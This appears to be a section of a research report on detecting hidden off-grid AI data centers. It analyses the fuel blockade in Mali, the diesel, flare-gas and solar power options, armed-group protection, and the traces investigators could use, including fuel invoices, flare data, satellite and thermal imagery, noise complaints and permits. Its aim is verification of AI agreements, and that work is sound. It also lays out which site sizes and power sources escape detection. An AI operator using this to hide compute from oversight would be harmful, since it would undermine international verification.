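Mali is landlocked, and nearly all its fuel arrives by road. Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire account for almost 95% of it, according to the Egmont Institute's *Is Mali's Military Regime Running out of Gas?* On September 3, 2025, JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, declared a blockade in the west of the country and began burning tankers on the roads to the capital, Bamako.

Counts of the destroyed tankers vary. Bellingcat's *Mali under siege* (2025) found more than 130 by early December 2025. The Egmont Institute had already put the number above 200 after about two months, with around 15 drivers killed or abducted. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), an analysis from October, cites estimates of more than 300 for the whole campaign. Bellingcat's count is the lowest, perhaps because it could not document every attack.

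The blockade brought Bamako to a standstill in less than two months. BBC's *How jihadists have brought a nation to a standstill* described a taxi driver who had queued for fuel for more than four days in the autumn of 2025. Bus fares tripled in some parts of the city, and schools closed for two weeks. Many health facilities could not run their generators for long because they had no diesel. Backup generators offer little protection when the fuel shortage is also causing the power cuts.

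Reliable fuel prices are scarce. The October analysis repeats a claim that a liter rose from $25 before the blockade to $130 in July 2026, but even $25 is many times the normal price of diesel anywhere. The official price also matters less in a shortage, when buyers have to use the black market or wait.

The government responded with military escorts, which brought in 200 to 300 tankers a week from November 2025, according to ISS Africa's *JNIM's blockade tactics threaten West Africa's trade corridors*. Supply improved early in 2026, then worsened again. On April 25, JNIM and separatist rebels attacked several cities and killed the defense minister. Three days later, militants closed three main roads into Bamako (Amnesty International's *Mali* (2026)).

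By late summer the convoys were much larger. A Radio France Internationale dispatch from September, allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), reports that more than 900 tankers reached Bamako on August 30 and that most filling stations were open. Power cuts in Bamako had lasted about 15 hours, for up to three days in a row in some districts, but people there now had electricity for most of the day. Mopti still had power for only five hours a day, and Koro and Bankass had been almost without it for months.

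The convoys continued through the autumn. Kossonou's *Mali : afflux massif de près de 5 400 camions-citernes à Bamako* reports that 5,396 tankers arrived between the start of September and October 10. From November 13 to 19, the Bandiagara region ran out of both diesel and gasoline even though 1,277 tankers brought 58 million liters into the country, according to Journal du Mali's *Carburant : Bandiagara en rupture malgré les arrivages nationaux*. At the end of November, JNIM began blockading Tonka, a town near Timbuktu (allAfrica, *Mali*, 2026).

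### What a site would need from the convoys

The 10 MW reference site needs about 13 tankers of diesel a week, and the 1 MW site needs one or two. The table compares the larger site's needs with the tankers that reached Mali. The middle row counts only tankers that reached Bamako, so the growth in traffic is approximate.

| Period | Tankers arriving per week | Share a 10 MW site would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
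| November 2025 to mid-2026 | 200–300 | 4–7% |
| September 1 to October 10, 2026 | About 940 | 1.4% |
| November 13–19, 2026 | 1,277 | 1% |

During the worst months, a 10 MW site would have needed about 5% of the fuel arriving under escort, while the government was rationing fuel and giving priority to the army and its own offices. The site's operators could hardly have bought that much without help from powerful people. The 1 MW site would have needed about 0.5%, which a few black-market dealers might have supplied at a high price.

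Storage would have helped more with the first shortage than with the second. A site that filled a 30-day tank on September 3, 2025, would have run dry in early October if no more fuel came, just before the worst weeks in Bamako. In 2026 the supply was unreliable from late April until about mid-August. To run on stored fuel for that whole period, the 1 MW site would have needed around 700,000 liters, or 20 tanker loads. It could have reduced that to a little over half by slowing its chips to half power.

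The militants didn't have to destroy most of the tankers, because drivers refusing to go is a greater danger than the lost fuel. At 200 to 300 a week, about 10,000 tankers arrived between November 2025 and August 2026. Even if JNIM burned 300 in that time, it destroyed only about one for every 33 that got through. An operator that used 70 tankers of fuel a year and lost two could replace the fuel for about $100,000 at the untaxed December price. But by February 2026, some 4,000 empty containers were stuck in Bamako because truck drivers were afraid to take them back to Dakar.

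### Casualties in military fuel convoys

A 2009 study by the US Army Environmental Policy Institute counted soldiers and contractors killed or wounded during resupply in Iraq and Afghanistan in the 2007 fiscal year. It found one casualty for every 24 fuel convoys in Afghanistan and one for every 39 in Iraq.

The 10 MW site would need about 680 tankers a year. If they travelled in convoys of ten and casualties occurred at the Afghan rate, roughly three people would be killed or wounded every year. The 1 MW site would need seven convoys a year, so it could expect one casualty every three or four years. A solar site that got 10% of its power from diesel would need only one convoy a year, which is why the study interested Army advocates of efficient generators and solar power.

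These rates come from a war in which insurgents targeted American convoys, so they would greatly overstate the danger on an ordinary road. They could understate it for a hidden operator in a war zone, whose civilian drivers would have no armored vehicles or air support. Escorts are scarce even for governments. The October analysis of Mali cites ISS Africa's warning that the army could sustain escorts on only a few roads at a time, and for a limited period.

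### How diesel, gas and solar supplies fail

| Source | What stops it | How long full power lasts | How the operator restores it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diesel | A closed road, an export ban, frightened drivers or a price rise | Until the tanks are empty, usually days or weeks | Finds another route, smuggler or escort, usually at a higher price |
| Flare gas | A shut well, a damaged pipe, a new pipeline or a dispute with the field's operator | Minutes, unless a diesel generator takes over | Waits for the well to restart, or moves to another flare |
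| Solar and batteries | Theft, attack, storms or a failed inverter | Indefinitely after small losses; minutes if the batteries or inverters fail | Installs spare parts or replacement panels |

Diesel supplies fail slowly enough for the operator to react, and anyone with a truck or a boat can restore some of the supply. But the operator remains vulnerable to the next closure. A price shock like the one in 2026 can also end the supply without a blockade if the operator can no longer afford the fuel.

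Flare gas doesn't have to be trucked in or bought on the fuel market, but it depends on one oil field. When the field stops producing oil, the associated gas stops too, usually for reasons unrelated to the computers. Producers in North Dakota shut thousands of wells in the spring of 2020 because the oil price had collapsed. In the same year, Khalifa Haftar's forces shut most of Libya's oil production for about eight months in a political dispute. In July 2025, drones hit several fields in Iraq's Kurdistan Region, including Sarsang, one of the largest sources of flared gas there.

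A diesel backup could have powered a site at one of these fields for a few days, but the 1 MW site would have needed about 1.6 million liters, or 45 tankers, to run for eight months. Moving to another flare might not have helped, because the same dispute could have shut every field in the area.

Solar is the least exposed to a supply cutoff. After Thailand banned exports of panels, batteries and inverters, a compound that already had them could have kept running until something broke. The 1 MW desert site has 9 MW of panels but needs only 5 MW of them on an average day, so it could lose four in every nine to theft before it ran short in ordinary weather, though it would then have much less protection against cloudy spells.

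The batteries and inverters are much easier to disable because they stand close together. The site could still get through a winter night after losing one of its six battery containers, but would fall slightly short after losing two. A fire that spread through all six containers would shut it down, as would the loss of its three or four battery inverters, which an attacker with a rifle could probably destroy in minutes. The operator could store spares elsewhere, but replacing more than a few under an embargo would require more smuggling.

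Bad weather can do as much damage as an attack. In 2019, a hailstorm in West Texas damaged more than half the panels at a large solar farm. Replacing that many would take truckloads of new panels, and the supplier may no longer deliver.

A site with both diesel and solar power is harder to cut off than a site with only one, because the two rarely fail for the same reason. If the operator had stored a year's worth of diesel, a blockade would have to last more than a year before the site lost its backup, but a raid stops any of these sites, whatever its power source.

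### Protection by an armed group

An operator could pay an armed group to maintain its fuel supply and keep soldiers away. The BGF did both around Myawaddy. One of its officers owned the business that supplied the compounds' electricity, and the militia had long profited from smuggling fuel across the border. Burma News International's *Myanmar Militia Relocating Chinese Scam Operations to KNU Territory Near Thai Border* reports that when Shwe Kokko became risky in 2026, the militia rented vehicles at high prices and escorted the scam companies to new sites. Few hidden operators could have arranged such a move themselves.

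But the militia also cooperated with governments when it needed to. Besides handing over workers, it ordered Chinese nationals running online businesses to leave the border town of Payathonzu in February 2025, and that October it helped the army seize 30 satellite internet terminals at KK Park. It did not always enforce its orders, and a client could not know in advance which ones it would enforce. In 2024 its leader gave foreigners in Myawaddy's online businesses until October to leave, but most stayed.

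Pressure on an armed group also affects the companies it protects. In July 2026 the military government warned the DKBA's leaders, and scam companies on the militia's land began moving to Payathonzu, as Burma News International's *Telecom Scam Operations Relocate to Three Pagoda Pass Amid Crackdown Pressure* reports. Attacks by the group's enemies can also drive companies out, and the shelling that did so in September had hit one of the DKBA's posts.

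Mali's government temporarily banned the bus company Diarra Transport for agreeing to JNIM's religious rules so that it could keep operating. The government itself depends on Russia's Africa Corps, which has about a thousand people in the country, to help escort fuel convoys, and pays for this with mining concessions and gold-refining deals.

Protection therefore reduces the risk from roads, checkpoints and police, but leaves the operator dependent on one group's loyalty. The scam industry can buy some of that loyalty with yearly payments. Half of Shwe Kokko's estimated profit, or $96 million, went to the BGF, and destroying the business would have ended the payments. An AI operator that could not sell its computing might have much less to offer, so the militia might gain more by seizing its chips. The scam companies could also take their laptops and phones to another militia's land, while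 an operator with 16 tons of servers would need its protector's permission, and probably its trucks, to leave.

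## What an off-grid power supply reveals to investigators

Everyone around Myawaddy knew where the scam compounds were, but investigators would first have to find a hidden AI site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes looking for unauthorized data centers in electricity grid data, which a government could measure itself or obtain by espionage. An off-grid site doesn't appear in that data, but its operator needs diesel, gas or solar panels, which investigators can look for instead.

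### What a utility's records show

A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. How well this pattern identifies a hidden site depends on how many other customers share it, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. At 10 MW, the utility would notice the load, but smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and 137 known US cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock. At 1 MW, the site would resemble a large hotel or a cold-storage warehouse. At 100 kW, it would be one of millions of similar customers in the United States alone. Investigators therefore lose little evidence when a 100 kW or 1 MW site leaves the grid.

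A faster meter can show whether the computers are training a model, because training makes the load swing in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) concludes that a meter outside the operator's control can detect this in the power draw of a whole facility, and that hiding it is expensive. On the grid, a utility could install such a meter without entering the site. To meter an off-grid site, investigators would have to find it and get access to its cables.

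### How well satellites find the computers

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that sites of about 10 MW are mostly detectable if nobody has deliberately hidden them, mainly because of their cooling equipment. The computers for such a site fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building would look unusual. A 1 MW site has the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100 kW site has ordinary air-conditioning units.

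Koopmanschap and Barten support their 10 MW figure with a small test of software that looks for data centers in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites is a tiny sample, and because none was between 3.2 and 10 MW, the test can't show where in that range detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on this one analysis, that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and that a deliberately hidden site of 10 to 100 MW can't be ruled out.

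Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than searching a country for one. The research organization Epoch AI maps large AI data centers using satellite images, permits and other documents. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch warns that some sites are too obscure to appear in news or databases, and that it could miss many data centers below 100 MW. If software wrongly flagged 1% of a million buildings, investigators would have 10,000 false leads. The power supply could shorten that list, because few small buildings have a row of generators running all year or a large field of solar panels beside them.

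### Fuel purchases and deliveries

At a diesel site, the fuel supplier's invoices can take the place of the utility's records. A generator burns about 270 liters per megawatt-hour, so an investigator can estimate the site's average load fairly well from the invoices. They also show that the load is steady, because the site needs the same amount of fuel every week of the year, while a farm buys much of its diesel for planting and harvest.

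Koopmanschap and Barten count the electricity customers that a hidden site might resemble, but not the fuel customers. As a rough comparison, a long-haul truck burns about 55,000 liters of diesel a year, so the 100 kW site buys as much as four or five trucks, the 1 MW site as much as 44, and the 10 MW site as much as 440. A company that buys enough for 44 trucks and owns none would be worth a visit, although it might be a quarry or a remote hotel with its own generators.

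Invoices help only where suppliers keep them and the government can obtain them. The smugglers who supplied Myawaddy presumably kept none. There, investigators would have to see the fuel arrive, and satellites would miss most deliveries. If a tanker takes an hour to unload and the satellite takes one picture a day at a random time, a month of pictures would show about two deliveries at the 10 MW site. At the 1 MW site, it would take about four months of pictures to show one. People along the road would notice the traffic much sooner, and storage tanks remain visible between deliveries.

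### Flares that shrink or go out

A site that runs on waste gas changes the flaring that satellites measure every night. Three weather satellites carry an infrared instrument that detects flares, and the World Bank publishes the volume of gas burned at each flare. Its method counts only sources hotter than 1,100 °C, which excludes wildfires. The World Bank's *Updating the Global Gas Flaring Tracker and Data Methodology* (2026) describes an improved catalog that follows each flare from 2012 onward and captures twice as many flares as the earlier yearly catalogs.

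The new method can reliably detect flows as small as about 8,000 cubic meters a day, enough to generate 1.3 MW. The 10 MW site needs nearly eight times that much, which is more than the average flare burns, so it would put out most flares. The 1 MW site would reduce the average flare by about 13%, which investigators could easily mistake for normal variation in the well's output. The 100 kW site would reduce it by about 1%.

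Even a flare that goes out completely can have many innocent explanations. A pipeline may have arrived, the field may have shut, or the flame may have blown out, leaving the gas to escape unburned. The World Bank marks gaps in a flare's record as possible unlit flares. Investigators could narrow the explanations by comparing each flare's record with the field's oil production. If oil keeps flowing after the flame goes out, the producer should be able to explain where the gas is going.

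Investigators also can't use this method to find a site on a gas well that never had a flare. They would need the owner's production records or a report from someone nearby.

### Fields of panels

Solar sites are the easiest to see from above. The 10 MW desert site needs 380 acres of panels, more than 700 times the area of the building that holds its computers. Even the 1 MW site's 38 acres would cover about 1,500 pixels in free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which Epoch AI uses to spot land clearing. Investigators can also use archived images to work out when construction began.

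Solar farms are common, which makes a hidden site hard to pick out. A global inventory published in *Nature* in 2021 listed about 69,000 solar installations, and the world has built many more since. Unlike most large solar farms, an off-grid site has no power line to carry its electricity away. Nobody would normally build 9 MW of panels and six containers of batteries without a grid connection or a large customer next door. The 100 kW site is harder to identify, because four acres of panels might be powering a farm's water pumps.

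Construction also gives investigators a chance to detect a site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that optical and radar satellites are most useful while an underwater site is being built or serviced, because the work requires shipyards and specialized vessels. A solar site on land would also be busiest during construction, while a diesel site keeps receiving deliveries for as long as it runs.

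### Noise complaints about small gas-powered sites

The best evidence on sites too small for satellites to detect comes from Bitcoin mines that ran on gas without permits. Neighbors' noise complaints exposed several of them.

In 2020 the company Link Global started two gas plants in Alberta without approval, a 3.5 MW plant near Kirkwall and a 5 MW plant in Sturgeon County, each powering a Bitcoin mine. Residents near the Sturgeon plant complained about the noise, which led the provincial regulator, the Alberta Utilities Commission, to investigate (Bankes, 2021). According to the commission's *Allegations against Link Global Technologies Inc* (2021), its staff brought a case about that plant alone in March 2021. The Kirkwall plant had been running for more than eight months by then, and it was added to the case only as part of a settlement. The commission's *Decision 26379-D03-2022* (2022)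 adds a third unapproved plant, at Westlock.

Neighbors can notice much smaller sites. The Canadian Press' *Alberta Utilities Commission fines another unlicenced power generator mining bitcoin* (2024) reports that noise complaints exposed a generator running 87 mining machines on gas from a disconnected well. At a typical draw of about 3.5 kW each, the machines would have used around 300 kW, far below the size that satellites reliably detect.

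In Pennsylvania, Diversified Energy restarted a gas well that had been idle for almost a decade and used it to power a Bitcoin mine on public land. Capital & Main's *Fracking powered crypto mine in Pennsylvania shuts down without word to regulators* (2025) reports that the noise disturbed residents who were used to hunting pheasants there, and that state regulators cited the company for breaking air pollution and noise laws. It also reports that regulators discovered another unpermitted mine at a neighboring site in March 2023. The headline indicates that they were not told when the first mine closed.

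These cases can't show what share of small sites are exposed by neighbors, because the record leaves out sites that nobody complained about. The companies also weren't trying very hard to hide. According to its settlement, Link Global was unaware of the rules. A complaint is useful only if someone investigates it, which is less likely where an armed group protects the site.

### Thermal photographs of xAI's turbines

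xAI's turbines near Memphis show what investigators can learn once they know where to look. xAI announced the data center in June 2024 but said little about its power supply. Residents were the first to notice the turbines, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. When the center, an environmental group, asked the county for the permits that August, it learned there were none.

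In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Aerial photographs that the center dates to April 9 showed 35. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of them were running. Ordinary photographs could not show how many were in use, so the center arranged another flight with a thermal camera on April 24. Gas Outlook reports that 33 of the 35 were giving off heat, which indicated that they were running.

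xAI's next plant, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, took longer to attract attention. Earthjustice's *60 Day Notice of Intent to Sue* says that xAI began installing turbines there on August 1, 2025. The first public sign that they were running came in November, when neighbors complained about the noise. By February 2026, the site had at least 27 turbines with a capacity of 495 MW. Floodlight's *A different set of rules* later used a thermal drone to show unpermitted turbines at work. Even a company under close public scrutiny had been able to start building a large power plant about three months before the public learned that it was running.

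A hidden site that burns its own fuel would give off more heat than one on the grid. A 1 MW site gives off about 1 MW of heat on grid power and about 2.7 MW on diesel, much of it in exhaust at around 450 °C. The exhaust is too cool to appear in the World Bank's flare catalog, but a thermal camera on an aircraft or drone could easily detect it at close range.

Searching a whole country this way would take an enormous number of flights, and a hostile government could refuse them. Infrared satellites avoid that problem. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their computers never stop. Pollution is a weaker clue at this scale. A study based on NASA data found that nitrogen dioxide rose by only 3% after xAI began operating in Memphis, so the same method would probably miss a 10 MW site.

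### Whether leaving the grid hides a site

Generating electricity off-grid keeps an operator's power use out of the utility's records, but the fuel, land and equipment that replace the grid connection can be more conspicuous than that use would have been. Koopmanschap and Barten say that off-grid generation can defeat power monitoring at any scale, and that it may come to look normal as governments encourage data centers to bring their own power. They don't examine the fuel, land and equipment in detail.

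| Power supply | 100 kW | 1 MW | 10 MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid | Looks like millions of other customers | Looks like a large hotel or cold store | Stands out to the utility, but resembles a factory or Bitcoin mine |
| Diesel | One small generator; a tanker about every eight weeks | One or two large generators; a tanker about every five days | Eight or more large generators; nearly two tankers a day |
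| Flare gas | No measurable change in most flares | A small change in an average flare | Puts out most flares |
| Desert solar | 4 acres of panels | 38 acres of panels and 6 battery containers | 380 acres of panels and 54 battery containers |

Going off-grid probably makes a 10 MW site easier to find. Satellites can already detect its cooling equipment, and every alternative to the grid adds something else to look for. A 1 MW site becomes harder to find in a central database but easier for people nearby to notice. A 100 kW site is hard to identify with or without a grid connection, and diesel is probably its least conspicuous off-grid source, because generators of that size are common on farms and building sites.

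The growth of commercial off-grid power gives a hidden site only limited cover, because a legal plant usually has a permit. Investigators can compare the generators they see with the permits on file, as the Southern Environmental Law Center did in Memphis.

The comparison works only if the register is complete. County officials in Memphis treated temporary turbines as exempt from permits until the US Environmental Protection Agency stated in January 2026 that even portable ones need them. Alberta exempts plants below 10 MW if their owners use all the power themselves and meet noise and environmental rules. Registers may therefore be least complete for the small sites that satellites also miss. A government could register smaller generators, but it would then have to process paperwork from thousands of farms and hospitals.

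Scher and Thiergart propose monitoring off-grid generation as well as public grids. Their example, 100,000 H100s drawing about 130 MW, is much larger than any of the reference sites, and they warn that a state might secretly generate even that much power, since some naval reactors are powerful enough. They think searching for data centers may work above about 50,000 chips. The traces in the table suggest that watching off-grid generation could be useful down to about 10 MW, at least as a source of leads.

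People may be a better source of evidence than satellite images. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat such images as a supplement to stronger methods, including whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work. They also consider information from suppliers and inspections for undeclared clusters. They note that the success of a whistleblower program depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. An off-grid site adds fuel drivers, generator mechanics, oil-field workers or solar installers to that number. Baker and colleagues focus on projects that use thousands of chips for months, so the 1 MW site, with 1,000 chips, is a little below that scale.

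None of these traces proves that a site is running AI, so inspectors eventually have to go inside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that a large data center is unmistakable from the inside, although inspectors would still have to tell AI servers from mining machines. Fuel costs can help them decide which sites to visit first. A site that burns full-price diesel and claims to be mining Bitcoin would be a good early choice, because mining revenue doesn't come close to covering that fuel.
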